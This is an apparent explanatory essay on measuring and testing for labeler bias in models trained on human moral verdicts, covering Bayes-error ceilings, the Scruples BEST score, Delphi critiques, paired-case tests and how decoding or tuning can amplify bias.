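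Developers don't know p, but they can collect m labels for each case and estimate p as the share of "wrong" verdicts. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the Bayes error computed from these shares is too low on average, which makes the best possible agreement look too high. With one label per case, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero. With several labels, the estimate treats the majority answer in the sample as the more common answer among labelers, but some of these majorities are due to chance. In the 1,000-case test, the estimated limit on label agreement would average 83 percent with three labels per case, 80.1 percent with five and 78.4 percent with ten, compared with a true limit of 78 percent.

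Ushio and his coauthors prove that the downward bias on a case is at most

p(1 − p) / (m |2p − 1|)

or √(π/2m), whichever is smaller. Cases on which labelers mostly agree therefore need few labels. Near an even split, the first expression becomes very large and only the second limits the bias, so the guarantee improves much more slowly as labels are added. For a set of 10,000 pictures with about 50 labels each, their result limits the bias to 0.00276, while an earlier bound allowed up to 0.557.

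This method requires labels from the same distribution as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues show the problem with mismatched labels using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its original labels are about as reliable as if people had seen the pictures at full size. Other researchers later collected about 50 labels per picture from people who saw only the shrunken versions, which are harder to recognize. For the task of separating animals from everything else, the Bayes error estimated from the later labels is higher than an existing model's 0.05 percent error rate on the original labels. No model can be expected to beat the true Bayes error, so the estimate must be too high for that test. A developer could likewise overestimate the Bayes error by using verdicts from people who read one-line summaries of moral cases, then testing a model against verdicts from people who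 read the full stories.

Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that needs one label per case from the right distribution. They sort the cases by the distorted shares and find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that fits the new labels with the smallest squared error, a step called isotonic calibration. They then estimate the Bayes error as the average of min(p, 1 − p) over the fitted probabilities. This estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows, provided the distortion has not changed the order of the cases.

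One might hope to use the same procedure to remove a shared bias, with correct verdicts as the new labels. But shared bias can change the order. Suppose the correct verdict in the 1,000-case test is "wrong" for half of the cases of each kind. There are then four groups:

| Cases | Share of labelers who say "wrong" | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | acceptable |
| 100 | 30% | wrong |
| 100 | 70% | acceptable |
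| 400 | 80% | wrong |

A non-decreasing sequence can't rise at 30 percent and fall at 70, so the best fit assigns 0.5 to both middle groups. The estimated Bayes error is then 10 percent, although a model that had learned the correct verdict for each description would make no errors.

The new labels must also measure what the developer thinks they measure. In another application, Ushio and colleagues use reviewers' average scores for 32,829 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the decision to accept or reject each paper as the new label. They interpret the Bayes error as the chance that the best possible reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. This assumes that the decisions reliably identify good papers. If the conference tends to reject good papers on unfashionable topics, the estimate will count those rejections as correct.

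### Scruples and the BEST score

The best-known estimate of this kind for moral verdicts comes from *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), a collection of stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, and half of the anecdotes have eight judgments or fewer. Commenters choose among five answers: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the story needs more information.

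With five answers, the best possible agreement on a case is the share of labelers who give the plurality verdict. Eight votes are too few to read that share off reliably, so Lourie and colleagues estimate the limit with a method they call BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus):

1. Count the votes for each answer on each anecdote.
2. Fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over possible splits, to the counts from the whole corpus. It describes how common lopsided and even splits are.
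3. Add each anecdote's own counts to the parameters of this distribution. The result is a distribution over the splits that are plausible for that anecdote.
4. Draw one split for each anecdote and score it against the actual votes, as if it were a model's prediction.
5. Repeat the draw 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

In one anecdote, the author closed the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson. Seven votes are too few to show that everyone on the forum would agree. If the distribution fitted in step 2 counted as two extra votes, divided in the proportions of the whole corpus, the splits drawn for this story would average about 90 percent of votes against the salesperson.

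The researchers checked the method in simulations where they knew the true limit. Its estimate of the accuracy limit was off by 0.1 percent when the simulated data imitated the anecdotes and by 1.1 percent when each case had only three labels.

The corpus also includes Dilemmas, a set of 10,000 pairs of actions, such as asking someone to quiet a toddler in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Five crowd-workers say which action in each pair is less ethical. The table shows results on the test sets. Macro F1 measures how well a model identifies each possible answer, giving the answers equal weight. Higher macro F1 and lower cross-entropy are better.

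| | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | – | 1.609 | – | 0.693 |
| Best model on each measure | 0.305 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| Human performance | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

Human performance is well below BEST because one person's opinion can differ from the most common one, which the ideal predictor always gives. For cross-entropy, BEST estimates the entropy of the labelers' distribution, so the gap between a model's loss and BEST estimates the model's divergence from that distribution. The gap was about 0.29 nats on the anecdotes and 0.07 on the dilemmas, so the models of the time, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, were close to the limit on the dilemmas' short descriptions but far from it on the anecdotes' full stories.

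BEST assumes that people vote independently, but commenters on the forum can see earlier comments. If the first few comments influence the rest, the votes on a story will agree more than they would have if people had judged from the text alone. A model that reads only the story can't predict which way the early comments went, so BEST may set the limit too high. BEST is also not a strict maximum for F1, because Lourie and colleagues score the most probable answer, which they note is not the best choice for every measure.

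BEST also doesn't measure moral correctness. Its ideal predictor, which Lourie and colleagues call an oracle, has information about how a randomly drawn labeler would vote on each story, but not about who was in the wrong. They present the work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge rather than what they should judge. A model with a macro F1 of 0.707 on the anecdotes would have learned the forum's opinions about as well as possible, but we still wouldn't know what share of its verdicts were morally correct.

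### Later results on the corpus

Developers have since used the corpus for both training and testing. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Delphi learned to compare two actions from the Dilemmas, with the labels reversed so that it picks the more acceptable one. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis (2022) collected data from the same forum and trained BERT to predict the verdict on a post, using the verdict in its most popular comment as the label. The best accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 86 percent for identifying the verdict that a given comment supports.

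Larger language models have not clearly closed the gap. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the corpus. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.684 on the Dilemmas, and GPT-4o, without this training, had 0.669. Both are worse than the much smaller RoBERTa's 0.566 and only slightly better than giving each answer an equal chance. Overconfidence may explain part of GPT-4o's result, because the model usually put about 90 percent probability on one of the two answers. Cross-entropy penalizes this heavily when labelers are split, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4o often picked the less common answer.

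*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the anecdotes with ten ways of wording the prompt. With the best prompt for each model, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the forum's label 65.6 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0 percent, GPT-4.1 59.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 59 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with BEST because Lourie and colleagues report macro F1, while Thomas and colleagues report accuracy and a version of F1 that gives common answers more weight. Newer models may do better, but the test measures agreement with the dataset's labels, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

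### The share of cases where the plurality is correct

A model that perfectly predicts the labelers' most common verdict is right as often as a majority vote of very many labelers. The accuracy ceiling is therefore the share of cases on which that verdict is correct, which is 80 percent in the 1,000-case test. If the bias misled 51 percent of labelers on the 200 affected cases instead of 70 percent, the ceiling would still be 80 percent, but the best possible label agreement would fall from 78 percent to 74.2 percent.

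More labels or a larger model can't raise this ceiling, because they only bring the model's predictions closer to the labelers' distribution of verdicts, and 70 percent of those verdicts are incorrect in the 200 biased cases. An imperfect model may get some of these cases right by failing to learn the bias, but it will get them wrong as it learns to predict the labelers more accurately.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a more general result. They measure how much a case's labels reveal about the correct answer. If p is now the share of labelers who give the correct verdict, and only one verdict is correct, their measure for yes-or-no questions is

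max((p − ½) / ½, 0)

The signal is 0.6 on the 800 cases and zero on the other 200. The proof shows that if a share ε of cases may have no signal, no learning method can guarantee an extra error below ε/2 on yes-or-no questions, however many labels it has. Extra error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier for the correct answers. Training on the labels as they are guarantees an extra error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as labels are added.

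With ε = 0.2, the first figure is 90 percent correct verdicts and the second is 80. A developer who knew which 200 cases were affected could reach 90 percent by flipping a coin on each, which would get about 100 of them right. One who also knew that most labelers were wrong on those cases could reverse their verdicts and get all 200 right. Neither fact can be learned from the labels, so a model that only predicts labelers can get at most 80 percent right.

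### Corrections for rater noise

Since noisy test labels lower every model's score, test designers sometimes correct for them. The simplest correction divides a model's agreement with the labels by the highest possible agreement. In the 1,000-case test, this gives the biased predictor 78/78, or 100 percent, and the correct model 70/78, or about 90 percent.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, describe a more elaborate correction for numerical ratings, developed for programs that grade essays and spoken answers. It compares the model's score M with a "true" score T:

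PRMSE = 1 − E(M − T)² / Var(T)

Nobody observes T, but if two raters score some of the same answers, their disagreements show how much of the variation in the ratings is rater error. We can subtract that error and then compute the formula. In a simulation with 10,000 answers, an uncorrected measure of the same program's performance ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on how well the raters agreed. The corrected measure stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the actual value of 0.80.

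The correction works for random error but not for shared bias, because Loukina and colleagues define the true score as the average rating from infinitely many raters. For moral ratings, that average is c(x) + b(x), so the standard the model has to match includes the shared bias.

For example, suppose correct ratings have a variance of 4 across cases. The shared bias averages zero, is unrelated to the correct rating and has a mean square of 1. Individual labelers' ratings vary around the pool's average with a variance of 3.

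| Model's prediction | Score against single ratings | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rating plus shared bias | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Correct rating | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both scores rise, but the correct model still comes second. Loukina and colleagues say that the correction makes no difference when comparing systems tested on the same human labels. It is meant for comparing results from datasets whose raters differ in reliability.

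### Auditing a sample

To estimate the accuracy ceiling, a developer can draw cases at random, decide the correct verdict for each by the chosen standard, and count how often the plurality verdict matches it. With 200 cases and a ceiling of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Each case also needs enough labels to identify the plurality verdict. Fifteen labels identify it 95 percent of the time when labelers split 70/30, but only 53 percent when they split 51/49.

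The people who decide the correct verdicts must not share the labelers' bias, or the estimate will be too high. If they make the same mistake as the majority on half of the biased cases, the estimated ceiling will be 90 percent instead of 80. Without outside verdicts, the labels from the 1,000 cases are equally consistent with a ceiling of 100 percent, because the 200 cases could be harder ones on which 70 percent of labelers are right. The best possible label agreement would still be 78 percent.

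## How to test a model trained on human verdicts for inherited bias

To test a model for a particular bias, a developer can change only the feature of a case that might trigger it and see how much the model's verdicts change. Scoring the model against its labelers' verdicts can't show which of their biases it has learned.

### The paired-case test

Suppose a developer suspects that people in the seaside town judge tourists more harshly than neighbors. The test has four steps:

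1. Write pairs of cases that differ only in the suspect feature. For example, each of 50 stories about rudeness could have one version with a tourist and one with a neighbor.
2. Collect ratings of both versions from the pool of labelers that supplied the training data, and subtract one average from the other.
3. Run the model on both versions and subtract its ratings in the same way.
4. Compare the labelers' gap with the model's gap.

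Let x₁ be the version with the tourist and x₀ the version with the neighbor. The labelers' average rating is c(x) + b(x), the correct rating plus the shared bias. The model's rating adds an error of its own, m(x). The two gaps are then

labelers' gap = [c(x₁) − c(x₀)] + [b(x₁) − b(x₀)]

model's gap = labelers' gap + [m(x₁) − m(x₀)]

If the chosen standard treats the feature as irrelevant, the two versions should get equal ratings, and the gap in the labelers' ratings is all bias. If the standard treats the feature as relevant, it must also specify how large the gap should be. For example, labelers might rate an accident with a thousand victims one point above one with ten. A standard that adds 1.5 points for each tenfold increase requires a gap of three points, so the labelers' gap is two points too small.

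The test misses any bias that affects both versions of a pair equally. The pool divided equally among groups A, B and C rated every harm one point too low regardless of the victim's group, so pairs that differ only in the victim's group would show no gap.

Each labeler should see only one version of a story, chosen at random. People who see both may notice the difference and even out their answers, whereas the training labels usually came from people who saw a single version. After collecting the ratings, the developer can show both versions to the same people and ask whether the difference should affect the verdict. If they say no, the gap between the ratings of the two versions is an error by the labelers' own standard.

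The comparison is more precise when the labelers and the model judge the same stories. Suppose 20 people rate each version of the 50 stories, their ratings have a variance of 3, and the true gap varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 1. The labelers' average gap then has a standard error of about 0.16. If the model's gap on each story is usually within half a point of the labelers' gap, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.10, because the variation between stories mostly cancels.

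For yes-or-no verdicts, the developer should compare the share of labelers who call an act wrong with the probability the model gives to "wrong", not with the model's top answer. If 55 percent of labelers call the tourist's act wrong and 45 percent call the neighbor's act wrong, a model that matches them exactly has a 10-point gap in its probabilities but gives opposite top answers. If the shares are 90 and 70 percent, the gap is 20 points, but the top answer is "wrong" for both acts.

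Measuring agreement with the labels can't replace this test, because the model that reproduces the bias scores higher, as in the 1,000-case example. The difference in scores is also easy to overlook if the bias affects few cases. If tourists appear in 2 percent of a benchmark's cases and 70 percent of labelers judge those cases wrongly, the biased model scores only 0.8 points higher than an otherwise identical model that judges them correctly.

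### Inherited bias and the model's own mistakes

The difference between the two gaps measures the model's own contribution. With a feature that should not matter, the results might look like this:

| Labelers' gap | Model's gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | The model reproduces the labelers' bias |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | The model reproduces only a quarter of it |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | One point of the gap is the model's own |
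| 0 | 2.0 | The whole gap is the model's own |

A model can also change its answer because the wording changed, regardless of meaning. Replacing "Tom" with "Ahmed" changes the spelling as well as the likely nationality. Control pairs, which differ only in two names from the same group, can measure this sensitivity. If replacing "Tom" with "Ben" changes the model's ratings as much as replacing "Tom" with "Ahmed", the gap between "Tom" and "Ahmed" is weak evidence of nationality bias.

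Even if a model's bias matches its labelers' exactly, that doesn't prove the model learned it from their verdicts. Most moral predictors start from a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, which may contain the same bias. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both people and language models tend to blame driverless cars, but the source of such a bias is especially hard to identify in general chatbots.

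A developer who controls the training can separate bias learned from the verdicts from bias already in the language model. They can run the tourist and neighbor pairs on the language model before it has seen any verdicts. They can also train a second copy after swapping "tourist" and "neighbor" at random in the training descriptions and leaving the verdicts unchanged. That copy can't learn from the verdicts to treat tourists differently, so any remaining gap has another source.

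### A transformer trained on Moral Machine choices

A small model trained from scratch could not have picked up bias from earlier training text. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built one in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, using data from the Moral Machine, a collection of 40 million human decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They used 5.4 million decisions by people who had also filled out a survey, held back 1.7 million unique scenarios for testing, and trained on the rest.

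The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with only about 104,000 parameters. Its input contains no sentences, only the number of characters of each of 23 types in each of the two groups. It outputs the probability that a person would choose to save one group over the other. Any preference for one kind of character must therefore come from the human decisions or from the model's failure to fit them.

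The model correctly predicted 77.1 percent of the held-out decisions. Other versions scored between 76.5 and 77.5 percent, so making the network somewhat larger hardly helped. Disagreement among people may account for most of the remaining 23 percent, but unique scenarios have only one decision each, which is too few to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial scenarios to find out which characters influence the model. They used linear regression to estimate how the presence of each character type in a group changes the probability that the model favors that group, holding both groups' sizes constant.

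| Character present in the group | Change in the probability of favoring it |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

Group size is constant, so each figure compares the character with the others who might have taken its place. The model is about 10 percentage points less likely to choose a group that includes a criminal than a group of the same size without one.

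Not every effect in the table is a bias. Participants in the kidney surveys mostly rejected wealth as a consideration but disagreed about criminal records. By that standard, the penalty for homeless people is easier to call an error than the larger penalty for criminals. The preference for pregnant women could reflect a belief that two lives are at stake.

The paired-case test needs the corresponding human effects as well as these model effects. Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, reported in 2018 that people's strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The model's positive effects for children and negative effect for old women fit the preference for the young. Its effect for cats fits the preference for humans less well, because it is slightly less negative than the effect for old women and half the size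 of the effect for criminals.

That mismatch doesn't show that the model would save a cat over an old woman, because the regression averages over groups of mixed characters and doesn't isolate choices between humans and animals. The artificial scenarios may also combine characters in ways the real ones seldom did, and training does little to constrain the model's answers in those cases. The comparison is therefore evidence that the model learned the direction of people's age preference, but it can't show whether the model's preference is weaker or stronger.

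A researcher could run the same regression twice on the held-out decisions, once with the human choices and once with the model's probabilities. The difference between the two estimates for old women would show how much of the penalty comes from the model rather than the human choices. With 1.7 million decisions, the human effect for a character who appears in a tenth of the groups would have a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point.

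Goel and colleagues found one defect in the model itself. Its answers could change when they swapped the order of the two groups, so they averaged its predictions over both orders. They also looked for biases inside the network, and associated the treatment of criminals mainly with the first of its two layers and the treatment of animals with the second.

In a related experiment, researchers gave each character a fixed weight derived from the model's own choices and predicted that the model would favor the group with the larger total. This rule matched the model on 92.1 percent of test cases, compared with 77.7 percent for always picking the more common answer. Disabling the 45 neurons most closely tied to the rule, out of 256 in one part of the network, lowered the match only to 90.8 percent and left most of the ranking of characters intact. These experiments help explain how the model computes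 its preferences, but none of them measures the labelers.

### Delphi's accuracy and its human-rights test

Delphi, by contrast, started from T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and was trained on commonsense reasoning before it was trained on moral verdicts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the Delphi work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi's training data as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, mainly from educated white Americans. They report that Delphi matched 92.8 percent of held-out labels, compared with 60.2 for GPT-3 and 79.5 for GPT-4, neither of which they had trained on these data.

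A version of the model trained on a thousandth of the examples already reached 86.9 percent agreement, which suggests that many of the test cases are easy. A model can do well on such a test regardless of how it judges the rare cases that trigger a bias.

The evaluators may also have shared the labelers' biases. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of Talat, Blix and colleagues' critique, describes how the Delphi team scored open-ended answers. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers who are prejudiced against a group will tend to find a prejudiced answer plausible.

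Jiang and colleagues tested for bias separately, with sentences based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 templates, such as "[identity] have the right to own property", with 213 identities to make 8,094 sentences. They assumed that everyone has every right in the declaration, so they counted any disagreement by the model as bias.

Delphi failed on 1.3 percent of the sentences, or about 105. The failure rate was 6.1 percent for identities defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, 3.0 percent for people from particular continents or regions, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent.

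The effect of that small change makes the failures hard to interpret. "People from North Korea have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about the law in North Korea, and rejecting it on that reading shows no prejudice. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about the tension between the world as it is and as it ought to be. They attribute the failures that remain under the "should" wording, including some about homeless people, to biases in the training data. That is plausible, but the human-rights test records only the model's judgments. Comparing them with the labelers' judgments would require crowdworkers from the same pool to judge the same sentences.

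In a follow-up experiment, the researchers collected new crowdsourced verdicts on questions that Delphi had answered badly in its public demonstration, many of them about social justice, and used them to train an improved model, Delphi+. Delphi+ failed on 0.7 percent of the original sentences, compared with 1.3 percent for Delphi. This is indirect evidence that some of the original failures came from a lack of relevant examples, because more verdicts with the same bias probably would not remove it. But the improvement may also reflect differences between the new labelers and the old ones.

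In another experiment, the Delphi researchers compared how human and model verdicts changed with context. They wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts, such as changing "ignoring a phone call" to "ignoring a phone call from my friend". When the context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's predictions always shifted in the same direction, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 percent of cases. The same method would be a paired-case test if it were applied to nationality or wealth.

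### Questionnaires about Delphi's moral outlook

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) used psychological questionnaires to investigate whose morality Delphi had learned. They wrote several differently worded prompts for each item, because Delphi's answers depended on phrasing, and converted the answers into scores.

On the first questionnaire, Delphi gave the most weight to personal autonomy, then to religious and purity concerns, then to community. On the second, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. On the third, which measures utilitarian attitudes, it agreed with every item about treating all people's welfare equally and none about harming someone for a greater good.

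Psychologists have found patterns similar to Delphi's among young, liberal and highly educated Westerners, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the people who labeled its data. This is evidence for inheritance, but it depends on two inferences. The first is that the annotators were liberal, which the researchers assumed from surveys of Mechanical Turk workers in general, as the available records describe the annotators only partly. The second is that the annotators would have answered the questionnaires like such people do on average, since the researchers used published averages and did not give the annotators the questionnaires. The text used to train T5 before the moral verdicts could also have produced some of the pattern.

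Short stories from earlier psychological studies gave less consistent results. In five of them, somebody does something disgusting but harmless, such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it. People whose ethics centers on autonomy usually don't condemn these acts, so Delphi's questionnaire scores suggested that it would accept them, but it classified all five as wrong.

Delphi also classified 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had given such breaches an average wrongness of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The simplest explanation is that Delphi made mistakes of its own. Its labelers may also have used "wrong" more loosely than the people in the earlier study, since the developers deliberately included judgments about manners in the training data. Asking Delphi's labelers about the salad would show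 which explanation is right.

A pair of cases can fail to isolate omission bias if they differ in more than whether the agent acts. Delphi classified torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb as wrong, but *not* torturing the person as a matter of discretion. Fraser and colleagues took this and similar answers as a sign that Delphi treats doing harm as worse than allowing it. But the two options also differ in their victims, since one person is tortured in the first and the bomb kills hundreds in the second. A better pair would keep the victim and the injury the same, as Rachels did with the two drowned cousins.

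These tests used the public demonstration after the developers had updated it to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the demonstration later ran Delphi+. Tests of a public system therefore measure the corrections along with whatever the model learned from its original labels.

### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral verdicts from crowdsourced ones. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Moral verdicts can't be checked the way those guesses were, by weighing the ox. In their view, a system that outputs moral verdicts learned from a crowd implicitly treats the average opinion as correct. They give the example of a model trained in a part of Europe where most people are prejudiced against Roma people, which could inherit that prejudice.

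A paired-case test could check that example. Labelers in such a region and a model trained on verdicts from there would both judge stories that differ only in whether the person is Roma.

In the journal version of their Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that a model built on crowdsourced morality is vulnerable to the crowd's "shared prejudices". They describe Delphi as predicting what particular people would say, and they don't endorse every verdict in its training data. Their defense draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that general principles of justice should also correct those judgments. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of that process, and they experimented with the second half by combining its predictions with explicit moral rules.

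They also argue that learning from many people reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, and cite evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. This stability suggests that a different pool of labelers would give similar verdicts, which makes bias specific to particular labelers less of a concern. It isn't evidence against biases that most people share, because those would also be stable across groups.

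Talat and colleagues respond to the claim that the model's verdicts are descriptive by arguing that a moral verdict is prescriptive by nature, whatever its developers call it. How much this matters depends on how people use the output. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used Delphi to select the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, where an inherited bias would influence what another system writes. But the two sides largely agree on what the model learns, and Delphi's developers expect it to reproduce prejudices that its labelers share.

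### Assertive wording and factual errors

Outside morality, researchers can often check labels against facts, which makes the labelers' bias easier to measure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people overlook factual errors in confident prose. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

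| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. The answers are not strict pairs, because the instructions changed their content as well as their tone, and cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be false. Comparing the crowdworkers' error rates with the researchers' helps account for this difference. Crowdworkers underestimated the error rate by about 5 points for cautious answers and 22 points for assertive ones, so assertiveness increased the underestimate by about 17 points. However, the researchers knew their own hypothesis, and they describe their checks as useful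 but not strictly unbiased.

The evidence that a trained model inherits this bias is much weaker. Other crowdworkers gave higher overall quality scores to answers that people found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained to earn high scores could become more assertive. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, with Cohere's Command 52B, which learned from preference scores by a different method. At the same quality score, Llama 2's answers were more assertive.

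The two models also differ in size, data and developer, any of which could explain the difference. Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary. A firmer test would be to train two copies of one model, one on labels from crowdworkers and the other on labels from people who had checked the facts. If the copy trained on crowdworkers' labels gave higher scores to assertive answers with the same errors, the labels would be the likely cause.

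## When a model is more or less biased than its labelers

A model's gap on paired cases equals its labelers' gap only if the conditions for convergence hold and the developer reports the predicted probabilities unchanged. Otherwise the model can be more biased than its labelers, less biased, or biased in a way they are not.

### Reporting only the top answer

If 55 percent of labelers condemn a harm to an insider and 45 percent condemn the same harm to an outsider, a model that reports only the top answer turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Sampling at a low temperature also widens the gap, but by less.

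| Temperature | Condemns harm to insider | Condemns harm to outsider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| Top answer only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Taking the top answer enlarges the gap between two shares of labelers only when the shares lie on opposite sides of 50 percent, and otherwise hides it. The effect on a whole test therefore depends on how many of its cases are close. Suppose the share of labelers who condemn harms to outsiders ranges evenly from 0 to 90 percent across cases, and the share for insiders is always 10 points higher. The top answer then differs in one case in nine, for an average gap of 11 points, barely more than the labelers' 10. If the outsiders' shares range evenly from 35 to 55 percent instead, the top answer differs in half of the cases and the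 average gap is 50 points. A test made up of disputed cases, as many moral benchmarks are, will therefore show a much larger bias in the model than in its labelers.

### Features the model cannot use

Deleting nationalities from the descriptions after the labelers have read them does not fully remove nationality bias, because the model can learn it from other details, such as the setting. Suppose labelers rate harms to foreigners 0.9 points lower than the same harms to compatriots, and foreigners are 60 percent of the victims in stories set in hostels but 10 percent in other stories. The best prediction without nationality is 0.54 points too low for hostel stories and 0.09 points too low for the others. Changing a victim's nationality no longer affects the model's rating, but changing the setting to a hostel lowers it by 0.45 points. That penalty also applies to harms to compatriots in hostels,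 which the labelers did not rate lower.

A model with too little capacity makes similar mistakes. If it can't distinguish a hundred victims from a thousand, it gives both accidents the same rating, so it is even more scope-insensitive than labelers who would add half a point for the larger one.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive exactly which errors a limited model keeps. Their result covers squared error and models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. The simplest such model finds the closest match to the labels among the functions it can represent. Split the labelers' error into the part that the model can represent, e_in, and the part that it cannot, e_out. If A is the error that the model would have even with correct labels, then

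labelers' expected squared error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

model's expected squared error = A + ‖e_in‖²

The model reproduces exactly the part of its labelers' bias that it can represent. For example, suppose the labelers' bias has a mean square of 1, of which 0.6 comes from the victim's nationality and 0.4 from how likable the storyteller sounds. A model that can represent nationality and all of the correct ratings, but not likability, has a mean squared error of 0.6. If the part of the correct ratings it can't represent has a mean square of 0.5, its error rises to 1.1, which is worse than the labelers' error of 1.

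The size of the labelers' error therefore doesn't determine the size of the model's. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula doesn't apply directly to ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, because the network's predictions are not linear in the labels.

### Early stopping and scarce labels

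Early stopping mostly affects rare features. If the features are unrelated to one another, each small step of training on squared error moves every weight a fraction of the remaining distance to its final value, and that fraction is proportional to the feature's variance. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it appears in half of the cases and 0.0475 if it appears in one case in twenty. When the weight on the common feature has covered 90 percent of the distance, the weight on the rare one has covered only 35 percent. If training stopped then, the model would have learned only 0.32 points of a 0.9-point discount for a group mentioned in one case in twenty.

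Stopping early also weakens legitimate considerations, though. A mitigating circumstance that appears in one case in twenty, such as the victim's consent, would also get only 35 percent of its proper weight. The model would inherit less of the bias but judge people who had consent too harshly.

Scarce data can make a model more or less biased than its labelers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings with a variance of 3, and only 20 of them concern tourists. The estimated gap between tourists and other people has a standard error of about 0.39, so a true gap of 0.9 could come out as low as 0.1 or as high as 1.7. Among 40 groups that the labelers treat no differently from anyone else, with 20 ratings each, about two will show a gap of more than three quarters of a point by chance. A model that fits those ratings closely will have biases that none of its labelers share.

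### Signals from pretraining and later tuning

A language model fine-tuned on only a few verdicts gives answers close to those it would have given before fine-tuning. Its pretraining text then works like additional labels from other people, who may be more or less prejudiced than the labelers.

Later tuning can change the answers more drastically. Developers often train chatbots to earn a high score from a model of human ratings, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If r(a) is the score of answer a and β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

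p_new(a) ∝ p_old(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to intervene in a moral dilemma. Raters slightly prefer replies that sound cautious, which gives "no" a reward advantage of 0.5. With β = 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of "no" by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. The raters may never have judged the dilemma itself, but tuning turned their mild preference about how an assistant should talk into a strong tendency to answer "no" to a moral question.

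### Weak-to-strong generalization

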